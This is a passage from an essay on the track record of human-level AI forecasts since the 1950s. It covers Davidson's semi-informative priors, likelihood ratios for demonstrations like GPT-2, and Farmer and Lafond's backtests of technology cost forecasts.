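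Muehlhauser concludes from this context that Simon may not have been predicting human-level AI at all. Langlois's reading seems better. Comparative advantage leaves work for people even when machines surpass them at everything, so the jobs Simon expected to survive do not weaken his technical claim. Simon made that claim just as strongly elsewhere in the essay, writing that in "much less than twenty-five years" it would be technically possible to replace "any and all human functions in organizations", and that it would be surprising if machines did not duplicate the brain's problem-solving within the next decade. But he also wrote that "we are much further from replacing the eyes, the hands, and the legs", which is hard to reconcile with machines being able to do "any work" by 1980.

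So the usual quotation misrepresents Simon's view of employment but not his view of the technology. Langlois thinks the essay's economic predictions have held up remarkably well. The technical ones failed at each of their deadlines: 1970 for problem-solving, 1980 for any work, and 1985 for every function in an organization. Simon justified them by saying that people could now write complex information-processing programs, which was true but didn't show how much work remained.

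### Good's moving date

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and codebreaker, published four estimates between 1959 and 1970, and Muehlhauser traced all of them to their sources. Good stated his uncertainty, which was unusual for the period.

In 1959 I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build "a really useful artificial brain" within a century. If so, he guessed it would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range of about 1972 to 1989. He expected people to use a good enough machine to design a better one, at which point "an 'explosion' will clearly occur" and machines would take over all the problems of science. In 1962 he predicted that this would happen in 1978 and cost about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine, one far beyond the cleverest person at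 every intellectual activity, would exist by the end of the century. By 1970 his estimate was 1994, plus or minus ten years.

In 1962, Good reasoned from evolution, which took billions of years to produce the human baby, though only a million of those years involved creatures in human form. He inferred that the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Reaching a baby's intelligence would then mostly take more money, and a baby Newton's would cost only a small percentage more. His view of which part is hard has something in common with Moravec's later argument about perception and movement. But nobody had built such a machine or could measure progress toward one, so the argument could not produce a date. Good introduced his date of 1978 with the words "for what it is worth, my guess", and Armstrong and Sotala list the estimate among those that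 rest openly on the predictor's feelings.

Between 1959 and 1970, the central predicted date moved back fifteen years, from 1979 to 1994. The comparison is a little unfair, because the later prediction was for an ultraintelligent machine, which is a harder target than the useful artificial brain predicted earlier. Still, a reader in 1970 could have noticed that the date had moved back by more years than had passed. Even 2004, the latest date in the 1970 range, was too early.

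### Minsky, and a quotation he denied

In 1961 Minsky, then 33, said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence", and that he believed Simon and his colleagues shared this view. Machines had not surpassed people when he died in 2016, but because he said "may", the statement was never strictly wrong. In 1967 he made a stronger prediction. He was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm", and that people would have "substantially solved" the problem of creating artificial intelligence. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that meant some time between 1992 and 1997. His evidence, much like Simon's, was that machines could play games and learn to play them, handle abstract mathematics and deal with expressions in ordinary language.

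Minsky also gave a rough estimate of the rate of progress, saying on a 1961 panel that the IBM 704 was solving problems "an order of magnitude more difficult" than it had two or three years earlier. He doubted that the 704, given more memory, could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, but he thought it possible. Muehlhauser notes that a 2015 smartphone is 2.9 million times faster than the 704. Nobody had a unit for the difficulty of a problem, so "an order of magnitude" was an impression, and it covered only the first few years of work. An editorial note at the start of Minsky's survey *Steps toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) described the field as in its "starting transient", an engineering term for a circuit's irregular behavior just after it is switched on, when measurements are a poor guide to how it will run later.

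The most extreme forecast of the period is probably not genuine. In the *Life* magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine "with the general intelligence of an average human being". The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and after educating itself for a few months it would reach "genius level". Darrach wrote that when he asked other researchers, a common reply was "give us 15 years".

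Minsky denied the quotation at once and wrote a long rebuttal. He later called the quotation "made up". Muehlhauser gives several reasons to believe him. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot Shakey and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that with the right equipment Shakey could explore the Moon for months without instructions from Earth, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. He also described watching Shakey roll along a corridor at about four miles an hour, find a block on a platform and fetch a ramp to reach it. Bert Raphael, one of the robot's developers, said that the team was changing computers during Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything. Raphael also said that many quotations in the article were imaginary or out of context.

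None of this establishes what Minsky believed in 1970. In the 1990s he recalled being much more cautious at the time, but Muehlhauser found no trace of that view in print before 1981. Minsky's 1967 statement is a safer guide to his views, and it was too optimistic about dates.

### The same machines, different conclusions

Some people who looked at the same programs, including the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider, did not foresee human-level AI in the near future. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) observed that a program for proving geometry theorems worked at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students and made similar mistakes. Licklider thought that Newell, Shaw and Simon's newer program, the General Problem Solver, might remove some of the limits on what machines could do. He was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the "distant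 future", but in the meantime he wanted to build partnerships between people and computers. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. That left about fifteen years to use such partnerships after they were developed, though Licklider wrote that the period could be as short as 10 years or as long as 500.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave AI its name. In 1961 he said that computers did long calculations easily but did badly at pattern recognition, judgment and insight, and that these might need "a different type of computer than any we have today". He guessed that in such a machine "single components do not carry out simple, easily described functions", and that the machine might be very hard to invent. The neural networks that now recognize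 images and translate text fit this description well, although they run on digital computers rather than the new kind of hardware he had in mind. In 1963 he wrote that he expected no spectacular results from simulated nerve networks "within the next decade or two", barring a breakthrough in the study of the brain. He thought that machines becoming smarter than people and taking over was "a long way in the future", if it ever happened.

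Shannon was cautious, but not because he thought technology moves slowly. He warned that forecasts are often too conservative because people extend the past in a straight line while science grows exponentially. People also fail to foresee sudden changes of kind, and predict faster trains when they should have predicted airplanes. He named a missing idea and declined to guess when someone would have it. Since the problem depended on insight, no one could honestly have said much more.

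John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, was even more skeptical. At the 1961 panel, McCarthy, who had organized the Dartmouth workshop, told him that his picture of computing was "static" and partly obsolete. Pierce was not persuaded, and when Minsky offered to bet on what the IBM 704 could eventually read, he answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

McCarthy later became known for his caution, saying in 1977 that human-level AI would take "five to 500 years", a range that excludes very little. He thought the field needed conceptual breakthroughs and said "What you want is 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first. But Muehlhauser found no record of the "five to 500" remark before 1977, and Moravec reports that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine within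 a decade. He may have become cautious because the project missed that goal.

Muehlhauser tried to imagine what he would have believed at the time. With less than fifteen hours of study, spent mostly talking to people like Simon and Minsky, he thinks he could well have been swept up in the excitement. With more than forty hours, he thinks his views would probably have been closer to Shannon's and Pierce's, especially after 1965, when he could have read Dreyfus's critique. He admits that nobody can run this test without already knowing the outcome, but Shannon's and Pierce's remarks were public, and a careful reader could have found them at the time.

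### What the field as a whole expected

Famous quotations come from people who wanted to make predictions. Most early publications on AI gave no dates at all, and Muehlhauser suggests that the skeptics simply had less reason to write. The earliest survey he found, from 1972, is therefore valuable. The British researcher Donald Michie published it the next year, and Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society*, presented the results again. It covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence and asked when computers would show intelligence at an adult human level. Twenty-seven percent said within 20 years, 32 percent said in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent said later than that. (Rounding takes the total to 101.)

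Those answers implied dates of 1992 and 2022. Since no machine met the description by 2022, 59 percent of the respondents were too optimistic. If the answers in the 20-to-50-year group were spread evenly, half of all respondents expected human-level AI by about 2014, 42 years after the survey. That median was much less optimistic than Simon's prediction. Only about one in four respondents expected human-level AI within 20 years, the view that now represents the era. The survey came after several disappointments, so opinion in 1960 may have been more optimistic, and the respondents apparently did not say how confident they were.

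After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as something that might arrive within a few decades. Excitement returned in the early 1980s over expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's rules to a narrow task. One of them, R1, helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure computer orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Yet expert systems led to fewer predictions of human-level AI than earlier programs that had no practical use. In the collection he studied, Muehlhauser found only three individual forecasts published between 1971 and 1992, all based on trends in computing power rather than on expert systems.

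### Ninety-five predictions

The individual cases suggest that forecasters tended to place AI about twenty years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala tested this with a database that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter assembled at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI). It contained 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave some sort of date for human-level AI.

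To compare the predictions, Armstrong reduced each to a single year. For a range, he used the midpoint, rounded down. If a predictor named the year with a 50 percent chance, Armstrong used that year, and if a source collected several experts' opinions, he used the median opinion. If a prediction was for only a partial AI or for a superintelligent one, he used its date unadjusted. A phrase such as "within thirty years" was harder to reduce to one year, because it might describe a range or a deadline.

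These rules leave out a lot of information. Good's 1970 estimate is recorded as 1994, without his ten-year margin. Each survey counts as one prediction, so the 1972 survey of 67 scientists would have no more weight than a single journalist's prediction.

The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. Predictions most often placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, whether or not they were labeled "expert". Good's estimates from 1959, 1962 and 1970 would all fall in that range, at 20, 16 and 24 years.

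Armstrong and Sotala then looked at the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed, most of them made before AI funding slumped in the late 1980s. The gaps between when these predictions were made and the dates they gave were similar to those in the other groups. Armstrong and Sotala called this similarity "uncanny" and concluded that recent predictions might well suffer from the same errors as the old ones.

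The comparison between the failed predictions and the later ones has two weaknesses. A prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date was earlier than 2012, so the failed group excludes anyone who chose a distant year. Also, the same number of years leads to different dates depending on when the forecast was made. "Twenty years" meant 1980 when Simon wrote it and 2032 for someone writing in 2012. The similar distances are a reason to suspect that both groups chose their dates in the same way, but they aren't evidence that the later dates are wrong.

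A popular explanation of AI predictions, the Maes-Garreau law, holds that people predict AI for the end of their own lives, just in time for the technology to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, proposed the law in 2007 and named it after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. Armstrong and Sotala tested it on 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy. Only 12 of these, or 22 percent, fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, so the law failed the test. A wish to be saved from death does not seem to explain why people tend to predict AI in about twenty years.

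### The misread column

The paper's most damaging result, that experts and non-experts made similar predictions, rested on a mistake. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI timelines, found that the public database had no column identifying experts. One column recorded how each predictor had arrived at a date, with eight possible entries, including "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". Exactly 62 predictions were labelled "expert authority", the same number that Armstrong and Sotala had attributed to experts. The other 33 matched their count for non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala both agreed that they had misread the column.

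"Expert authority" seems to have meant either that an expert gave a date without reasons, or that a non-expert relied on what experts thought. An AI researcher who supported a date with a model was therefore classed as a "non-expert". So was Marcus Hutter, a theorist of machine intelligence, while Darrach, the *Life* journalist, was classed as an expert. Five people, including Good, Moravec and Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. These overlaps made up only a little over a tenth of the data, and AI Impacts found about ten entries that were obviously in the wrong group. But the two groups were too mixed for us to infer much about expertise from their similarity.

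Armstrong redid the analysis on an edited version of the data and grouped the predictors by occupation. One group was AGI researchers, who work specifically on artificial general intelligence, another name for human-level AI.

| Predictors | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
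| All | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers now resemble futurists, and both groups are more optimistic than ordinary AI researchers. This doesn't necessarily mean that AGI researchers know more, since people who expect human-level AI soon have more reason to work on it. Armstrong described the data as "incredibly sparse", and a few more predictions could noticeably change any of these percentages.

The predictions still cluster 16 to 25 years ahead, because finding that cluster doesn't require identifying the experts. Thirty-four of the original 95 predictions, or 36 percent, fall in that range. In the new analysis, every group except "others" still favors 10 to 25 years. The dates are still widely scattered, and the Maes-Garreau law still fails, since the test of it does not use the misread column.

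Muehlhauser raised a different problem, which correcting the spreadsheet could not fix. He found that 46 of the 65 forecasts in a later version of the collection, or about 70 percent, came from three sources. Five were from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close group of futurists who had met on internet mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. The people who gathered the data worked with MIRI. One of MIRI's founders belonged to the futurist group, and MIRI had created the website where most of Kruel's interviews appeared.

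Muehlhauser suspects that searchers with friends in machine learning would have found quite different forecasts, because people search where they know to look. The cluster of forecasts near twenty years may therefore reflect the views of a few social circles more than those of AI researchers in general. His count includes only five forecasts from the period that matters most here, far too few for statistical analysis.

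### What an old failure counts against

People have predicted human-level AI many times and been wrong each time, but the early forecasts were not independent. A handful of people made them, often based on the same programs, and Simon and Minsky knew and shared each other's views. Their failures are therefore closer to one failed method than to a long series of failed forecasts, which makes them weaker grounds for expecting the next prediction to fail.

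Forecasters in this period listed a few early successes, added an impression of how fast they had come, and named a date. They had no scale for progress, no measured rate, and no estimate of where human level lay. Their record is strong evidence against forecasting this way, whether from a theorem prover or a chatbot. It is much weaker evidence against extending a trend measured over many years, though that may fail for other reasons. Conversable Economist similarly noted in 2020 that overoptimism in 1957 did not prove later optimism groundless.

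Researchers who forecast AI with a careful model may still have to guess how many new ideas the field needs, and for that they rely on their own judgment, as Simon did. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) examined five well-known cases, including the proposal for the Dartmouth workshop. They found that experts were generally overconfident and that models did better than unaided judgment. The old failures are most relevant to the parts of a forecast that rest only on an expert's sense of the field.

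The joke that AI is always twenty years away does not show that a current twenty-year forecast is wrong. Suppose someone announced every year from 1960 onward that human-level AI would arrive within twenty years, and it arrives in 2040. The announcement would be wrong sixty times in a row and correct from 2020 on. Even the correct announcements would be uninformative, because this person would have made them whatever had happened in AI research. When many forecasts cluster at twenty years, some forecasters may be doing the same without realizing it. A reader can test a particular forecast by checking whether its date came from evidence that could have produced a different number, such as forty years or five.

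## What one system shows and what a series of systems shows

To judge how much a system like GPT-2 should change a forecast, a forecaster needs to know what the forecast would have been without it. Statisticians call the probability someone holds before seeing a piece of evidence a prior. Davidson (2021) looked for a reasonable prior for human-level AI that costs no more than people doing the same work. He wrote the report, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of advanced AI.

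In "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines", Tom Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, and received one update a year on how many people were working on AI, how much computing power they used, and whether they had succeeded in building human-level AI. This person has never heard of Deep Blue or GPT-2, so their prior doesn't already include evidence from any particular system. That makes it a good starting point for weighing a single system.

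### A forecast that ignores every AI system

The simplest version of the model treats each calendar year as an attempt to build human-level AI, with an unknown probability of success that stays the same every year. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace studied a similar problem, which was how to estimate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow knowing only that it has risen every day so far. For AI, Laplace's rule gives a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success in the next year after *n* years of failure. After 64 years of failure, the chance is 1/66 for the next year and about 20 percent within the next sixteen years.

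Davidson rejected this answer because the rule, applied in 1956 with no failures yet, gives a 50 percent chance of human-level AI in the first year of research and a 91 percent chance in the first ten. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, so the rule starts out far too optimistic, and it is still too optimistic after 64 failures.

He therefore let the first-year chance, *f*, take other values. After *n* failures, the chance of success in the next year is then 1/(1/*f* + *n*). (The full model has another setting, for how quickly failures lower the estimate, and this formula uses his usual value.) To get the chance of success within *N* years, multiply the chances of failure in each of those years and subtract the result from 1. The chance of failure is (1/*f* + *n* − 1)/(1/*f* + *n*) in the first year, (1/*f* + *n*)/(1/*f* + *n* + 1) in the second, and so on. The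 top of each fraction cancels the bottom of the one before, which leaves a short formula:

chance of success within *N* years = *N* / (1/*f* + *n* + *N* − 1)

Davidson's central value for *f* is 1/300. The 63 years from 1956 to 2019 passed without success, so the chance of human-level AI in the twenty years after GPT-2 is 20/(300 + 63 + 19), or about 5 percent.

The 63 years of failure barely affect this figure. In 1956, the same formula would have given 20/319, or about 6 percent, for the following twenty years. Someone who expected the problem to take centuries has little reason to be surprised by a few decades without success. The failures would have lowered the forecast of an optimist who began with Laplace's 1/2 much more, from 95 percent in 1956 to 24 percent in 2019.

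So the result depends mostly on the value of *f*, which Davidson chose by comparing AI with other kinds of projects. He listed 11 major achievements of science and engineering, which had taken a median of 75 years. Because such a list leaves out failures, he gave a serious field a 25 percent chance of reaching a central goal within a century, which corresponds to *f* = 1/300. Inventions that transform work and society have been so rare that he thought *f* should be below 1/130. Mathematicians resolve about 1 in 170 notable open conjectures each year, though he considered this the least relevant comparison. He called all these arguments fairly weak, and he preferred a range for *f* of 1/1000 to 1/100.

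### Adding one demonstration

Davidson also gives a simple example of how evidence should change a belief. God has tossed a coin to decide how a red button works. If the coin landed heads, each press has an 80 percent chance of making a popping sound, and if it landed tails, the chance is 1 percent. You press the button and hear nothing. Silence is about five times as likely under tails (99 percent) as under heads (20 percent), so the probability of heads should fall from 50 percent to about 17 percent, and the chance of a pop on the next press from 40.5 percent to about 14 percent.

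The factor of five is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if the other is. Under Bayes' rule, a forecaster multiplies the prior odds by this ratio. The prior odds of human-level AI by 2039 are 20 to 362. If a system like GPT-2 was three times as probable in a world that would reach human-level AI by then as in one that would not, the odds become 60 to 362, a probability of 14 percent. With a ratio of 10, they become 200 to 362, or 36 percent. The ratio would have to be about 18 to raise the probability to 50 percent.

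The same calculation for other first-year chances gives these probabilities of success within twenty years:

| First-year chance | No demonstration | Likelihood ratio of 3 | Likelihood ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 15% | 35% | 64% |
| 1/100 | 11% | 27% | 55% |
| 1/300 | 5% | 14% | 36% |
| 1/1000 | 2% | 5% | 16% |

Two people can agree about how impressive a system is and still disagree about the next twenty years, because they started with different probabilities. If both think the system was 10 times as likely to appear if human-level AI is coming within twenty years as if it isn't, someone who started at 1/100 now gives human-level AI a probability of about 9%, while someone who started at 1/1000 gives it about 1%.

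### How much a demonstration should count

A ratio of 10 is a strong claim, because it means that a similar system would have been ten times less likely to appear if human-level AI were more than twenty years away. But most early systems could easily appear decades before human-level AI, or in a field that stalls soon afterwards. The Logic Theorist, the perceptron and Deep Blue all impressed people at the time, but human-level AI did not follow any of them within twenty years.

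Since no probability can exceed 1, the ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the chance of seeing the system even if human-level AI is not coming within twenty years. Suppose a program with GPT-2's abilities was 90 percent likely to exist by 2019 if human-level AI was coming by 2039, and 60 percent likely if it was not. The ratio is 1.5, which raises a forecast of 5 percent to about 7 percent. With the first figure still at 90 percent, the second would have to be 30 percent for a ratio of 3, and 9 percent for a ratio of 10. These numbers are invented, but anyone who changes a forecast because of a demonstration has assumed rough values for both probabilities.

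Forecasters also tend to choose the demonstration after seeing it. If a walking robot or a new proof would have impressed a forecaster as much as a page of fluent text, the evidence is only that some demonstration succeeded. In a large field, that was nearly certain to happen within a few years whether or not human-level AI was near, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

In 1960, Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. With *f* = 1/300 and four years of failure, being 90 percent sure of this prediction requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 136. Fewer than one in 136 worlds where human-level AI takes more than twenty years would produce such evidence. The early programs that Simon listed in 1957 were much weaker evidence.

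The ratio is larger for a result that would be rare if progress were about to stall. One candidate is passing a test that critics had said in advance was beyond current methods, such as Bar-Hillel's box-in-the-pen example. Another is a single program that can do many unrelated tasks without separate engineering for each, which a narrow trick would not achieve. Evidence that the remaining work required only money and labor would be stronger still, but a demonstration seldom provides it.

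The ratios from several systems can be multiplied only if each system is independent evidence. Ten such systems with a ratio of 3 each would give a combined ratio of 3¹⁰, or 59,049, enough to make almost anyone certain. But when ten systems use the same method, once the first exists, the other nine are much more likely to appear whether or not the method can reach human level, so multiplying their ratios overstates the evidence.

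An early system can also lower a forecast, because it shows how much is missing. Davidson thought current AI systems might justify ruling out success in the next few years, and he suggested counting those years as failures in advance. If GPT-2's limitations ruled out human-level AI before 2024, only fifteen of the twenty years are left, and the prior falls from 5.2 to 3.9 percent. The same system can thus make human-level AI seem less likely in the early 2020s but more likely in the 2030s.

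### Objections to the prior

Some critics think the first-year chance is meaningless. A reader commenting on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an illustrated guide to Davidson's report, called the framework "useless", arguing that there is no clear-cut "first trial" and that even if there were, its probability wouldn't help predict the results of later trials. The objection has some force, because nobody could have built human-level AI by luck in 1956. Researchers had to make computers faster and invent better methods, and each step made the next one possible.

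Davidson tested how much this matters by modelling AI development as a sequence of steps that researchers must complete in order. In this model, the yearly chance of success starts close to zero, rises to a peak and then slowly falls. After a few decades, it agrees with the simple model to within a factor of two, because the person in isolation doesn't know how many steps are finished and there might be only one left. The simple model is therefore most misleading for the early decades and less so for 2019.

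The results change much more if several problems are known to be unsolved. Davidson worked through a case in which each remaining problem has a 20 percent chance of being solved by 2036. If three problems remain and their solutions are independent, the chance of solving all three is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. He considered independence an aggressive assumption, since one discovery may solve several problems at once. Still, a forecaster who thinks three problems remain should be much less confident than one who thinks only one does.

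Calendar years are also a crude way to count attempts, because far more people work on AI in some years than in others. Davidson's preferred alternative counts each 1 percent increase in total researcher-years of AI work as one attempt. Another counts increases in the computing power used to develop AI systems. Research work and computing power had both been growing quickly, so the years after 2020 contain more attempts than a count of calendar years suggests. His central estimate of the chance of human-level AI by 2036 is 4 percent with calendar years, 8 percent with researcher-years and 15 percent with computing power. After combining the three and giving some weight to the possibility that human-level AI will never arrive, he settled on 8 percent, with a range from 1 to 18 percent.

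With *f* = 1/300, the starting date has a modest effect on the estimate for 2036. Someone could argue that the relevant attempts began in 1650, when philosophers were trying to describe reasoning as a system of symbols. Starting then instead of in 1956 lowers the estimate from 4.2 to 2.3 percent. Starting in 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, raises it only to 4.8 percent. The starting date matters more with the optimist's *f* = 1/50. Moving it from 1956 to 2000 raises the estimate from 12 to 19 percent, because 44 years of failure no longer count.

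A commenter on *Report on Semi-informative priors for AI timelines* thought the prior should favor earlier dates for a different reason. If the number of people interested in AI forecasts keeps growing exponentially until AI arrives, about half of them will live during the last doubling, so a randomly chosen one should expect AI to arrive soon. But this argument has the same weakness as the perpetual twenty-year forecast, because people could have made it in any earlier decade when interest was growing, and they would have been wrong each time.

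The 5 percent figure is imprecise, and the table above suggests a range of 2 to 15 percent. It is mainly useful for showing how strong the evidence from a demonstration must be to justify a confident forecast. A forecaster who becomes nearly certain because of one program either started from an unusually high prior or assumed a likelihood ratio that few demonstrations could support.

### From a level to a rate

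Davidson thought this kind of prior was of little use when people can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is moving. With Moore's law, for example, extending the trend works better than counting years of failure.

A single system shows how far a technology has come but not how fast it is improving. The first commercial nuclear power plant opened in 1956, and solar cells found their first practical use in 1958, on the satellite Vanguard I. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that, after adjusting for inflation, solar modules were about 2,330 times cheaper in 2013 than in 1956, while nuclear electricity had become two or three times more expensive. An observer who knew both prices exactly in 1958 could not have told from them which would fall.

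A second price, from a later year, would have given a rate of change, but only a longer series could show whether that rate was steady. Farmer and Lafond worked out how far ahead one can forecast from a series of a given length, and how large the errors will be.

They used the natural logarithm of cost, so a cost that falls by the same percentage every year follows a straight line. In their model, the yearly change in log cost is a constant average, called the drift, plus a random shock. The standard deviation of the shocks, which measures their typical size, is called the volatility, *K*. Each shock is permanent, so if a shortage raises the cost in one year, the next year's progress starts from that higher cost, and the cost has no tendency to return to the old line. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift.

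Suppose a forecaster has seen *m* yearly changes in cost and wants to forecast the cost *τ* years ahead. The natural method is to average the *m* changes and assume that cost will keep changing at that rate. The forecast can be wrong for two reasons, even if the model is correct.

The future will bring *τ* new shocks that nobody can predict. Each has a variance (the square of its standard deviation) of *K*², and the variances of independent shocks add up, so together they contribute *τK*². The forecaster has also estimated the drift from only *m* changes, which leaves a variance of *K*²/*m* in the estimate. A mistake in the rate recurs in every year of the forecast, so the error is *τ* times as large and its variance *τ*² times as large, which gives *τ*²*K*²/*m*. Adding the two variances and taking the square root gives the typical size of the error in log cost:

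*K* √(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The second term, which comes from not knowing the true rate of progress, grows faster than the first as the forecast reaches further ahead. The two are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data. For a twenty-year forecast from five yearly changes, the terms are 20 and 80, so uncertainty about the rate accounts for four fifths of the variance.

The forecaster also has to estimate *K* from the same few changes, and may by chance have seen an unusually calm period. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond replaced the bell curve with Student's *t* distribution with *m* − 1 degrees of freedom, which gives large errors a higher probability. A 95 percent range extends 1.96 times the typical error in each direction under the bell curve, but 2.78 times under Student's *t* with five changes.

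### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with a backtest, which applies a forecasting method to past data as if the later data did not yet exist. They used 53 technologies, including transistors, hard drives, solar modules, DNA sequencing, polystyrene, American milk and Japanese beer. For each one, they took six consecutive years of costs, which gives five yearly changes, and forecast every later year in the data, up to twenty years ahead. They then moved the six-year window forward by one year and repeated the process, producing 6,391 forecasts in total.

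Technologies differ greatly in volatility, so an error that would be normal for DNA sequencing would be enormous for milk. The researchers therefore divided each error by the volatility they had estimated for that technology at the time, so that they could compare all the errors with a single predicted curve.

The errors grew with the length of the forecast roughly as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attributed this to autocorrelation, the tendency for a year of unusually fast or slow progress to be followed by another like it. Fast and slow years then cancel out less often. A run of fast years in the data also leads the forecaster to overestimate the drift.

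They let part of each year's shock in the model carry over into the next. A carry-over of 0.63 matched the forecast errors at nearly all horizons. They chose that number to fit the errors, so the match in overall size is not independent evidence. The match across twenty horizons is more impressive, since one number could easily have worked for short forecasts and failed for long ones. But estimates from the individual technologies averaged only about 0.25, too small to explain the errors, so the higher value may compensate for something else the model leaves out.

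Forecasts improved as the researchers used more past data, up to sixteen yearly changes, the most they could test widely. This suggests that rates of improvement were fairly stable, because older data would have made the forecasts worse if the rates had kept changing. When forecasts looked more than about eleven years ahead, actual progress was somewhat slower than predicted on average, though fewer technologies had enough data to test forecasts that long.

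### Twenty years of transistors

Transistor costs illustrate the formula over twenty years, the length of forecast considered here. In Farmer and Lafond's data, which cover 38 years, the log cost of a transistor fell by an average of 0.50 a year, with a volatility of 0.24. Over twenty years, that decline adds up to 10, so the median forecast is that transistors become *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, times cheaper.

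The ranges around that median are not in the paper but are calculated from its formulas. With five yearly changes, the typical error is 0.24 × √(20 + 80) = 2.4. Multiplying by 2.78 gives 6.66, and *e* to that power is about 780, so the 95 percent range runs from 1/780 of the median improvement to 780 times the median. With twenty yearly changes, the typical error is 0.24 × √(20 + 20) = 1.52, the multiplier is 2.09, and the factor falls to 24.

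| Yearly changes observed | Carry-over between years | Factor either way | 95% range of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | 780 | 28 to 17 million times |
| 20 | none | 24 | 920 to 530,000 times |
| 5 | 0.63 | 6,100 | 4 to 135 million times |
| 20 | 0.63 | 74 | 300 to 1.6 million times |

The third row is a rough guide, because Farmer and Lafond found that their formula for autocorrelated shocks works poorly with so few data. All four rows also assume that the forecaster's estimates of drift and volatility happened to equal the values for the whole series. Even so, the rows show how little five years of data reveal about the next twenty, even for a technology famous for its regular progress. A forecaster who knew the drift exactly would still face uncertainty of a factor of about 8 from future shocks alone.

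Taking more measurements within the same five years improves the estimate of the volatility but not of the average yearly change, which depends only on the first and last costs because the changes in between cancel out. Monthly data would reduce the factor from 780 to about 120, assuming independent shocks, and unlimited data from those five years would still leave a factor of about 110. A better estimate of the rate requires data from a longer period, and many new systems in a single year are a poor substitute.

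A forecast with a wide range can still give a useful answer. Suppose a product becomes practical once transistors are a thousand times cheaper. With five yearly changes and independent shocks, the formula gives an 87 percent chance that this happens within twenty years, and with twenty changes it gives 97 percent. If the product needs transistors a million times cheaper, the chances are 9 percent and 1 percent. The forecaster can be fairly sure in either case because both targets are far from the median. For a target near the median, at around 22,000 times cheaper, the chance is close to one half, and more data on the past rate would not bring it much closer to certainty.

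### What carries over to AI

AI forecasters can't apply these error ranges directly, because Farmer and Lafond studied only technologies that were getting cheaper. They began with 66 and dropped 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and refined sugar. They judged significance from the complete series, which a forecaster working from the first six years would not have had. The test could therefore have left out a technology that improved quickly for six years and then stopped. The data also came from published records, which seldom include decades of costs for abandoned products.

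This matters a great deal for an early AI system, because the main question is often whether its method will keep improving at all. Expert systems improved and made money in the 1980s, but they did not lead to human-level AI. The backtest shows how far off forecasts are when a technology keeps improving, but it doesn't estimate how often a promising technology stops improving.

Technologies that improved faster were also harder to predict. Across the 53 technologies, each extra 0.10 of yearly improvement in log cost came with about 0.08 of extra volatility. DNA sequencing improved fastest, by 0.84 a year, and had a volatility of 0.83. If AI follows the same pattern, rapid progress in recent years brings the median forecast date closer but widens the range around it.

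A more basic problem is finding a unit that keeps its meaning over time, which Farmer and Lafond said is a problem throughout technological forecasting. A kilowatt-hour of electricity did the same work in 2010 as in 1960, but a later television set is a much better product than an earlier one. They had to include cases like television sets anyway, because removing every doubtful series would have left them with very little data.

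AI is more like the television set than the transistor. A forecaster can measure the cost of getting a program to answer a fixed set of questions, and that cost may fall as regularly as the cost of a transistor. But a transistor that is 22,000 times cheaper still does the same job, and cheaper answers to old questions do not show when a program will be able to answer new ones. A forecast of human-level AI is a forecast of ability, which has no agreed unit.

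The trend in benchmark scores can change with how a forecaster expresses them. Suppose a program's score rises from 50 to 75 to 87.5 percent in successive years. The share of wrong answers has halved each year, which suggests steady exponential progress, but the yearly gain in correct answers has fallen from 25 points to 12.5, which suggests a slowdown. Both descriptions are accurate, and a forecaster can't tell from the scores alone which one to extend. A model's task time horizon is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate. This measure avoids the ceiling at 100 percent, though it depends on which tasks the testers choose.

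### Time or effort

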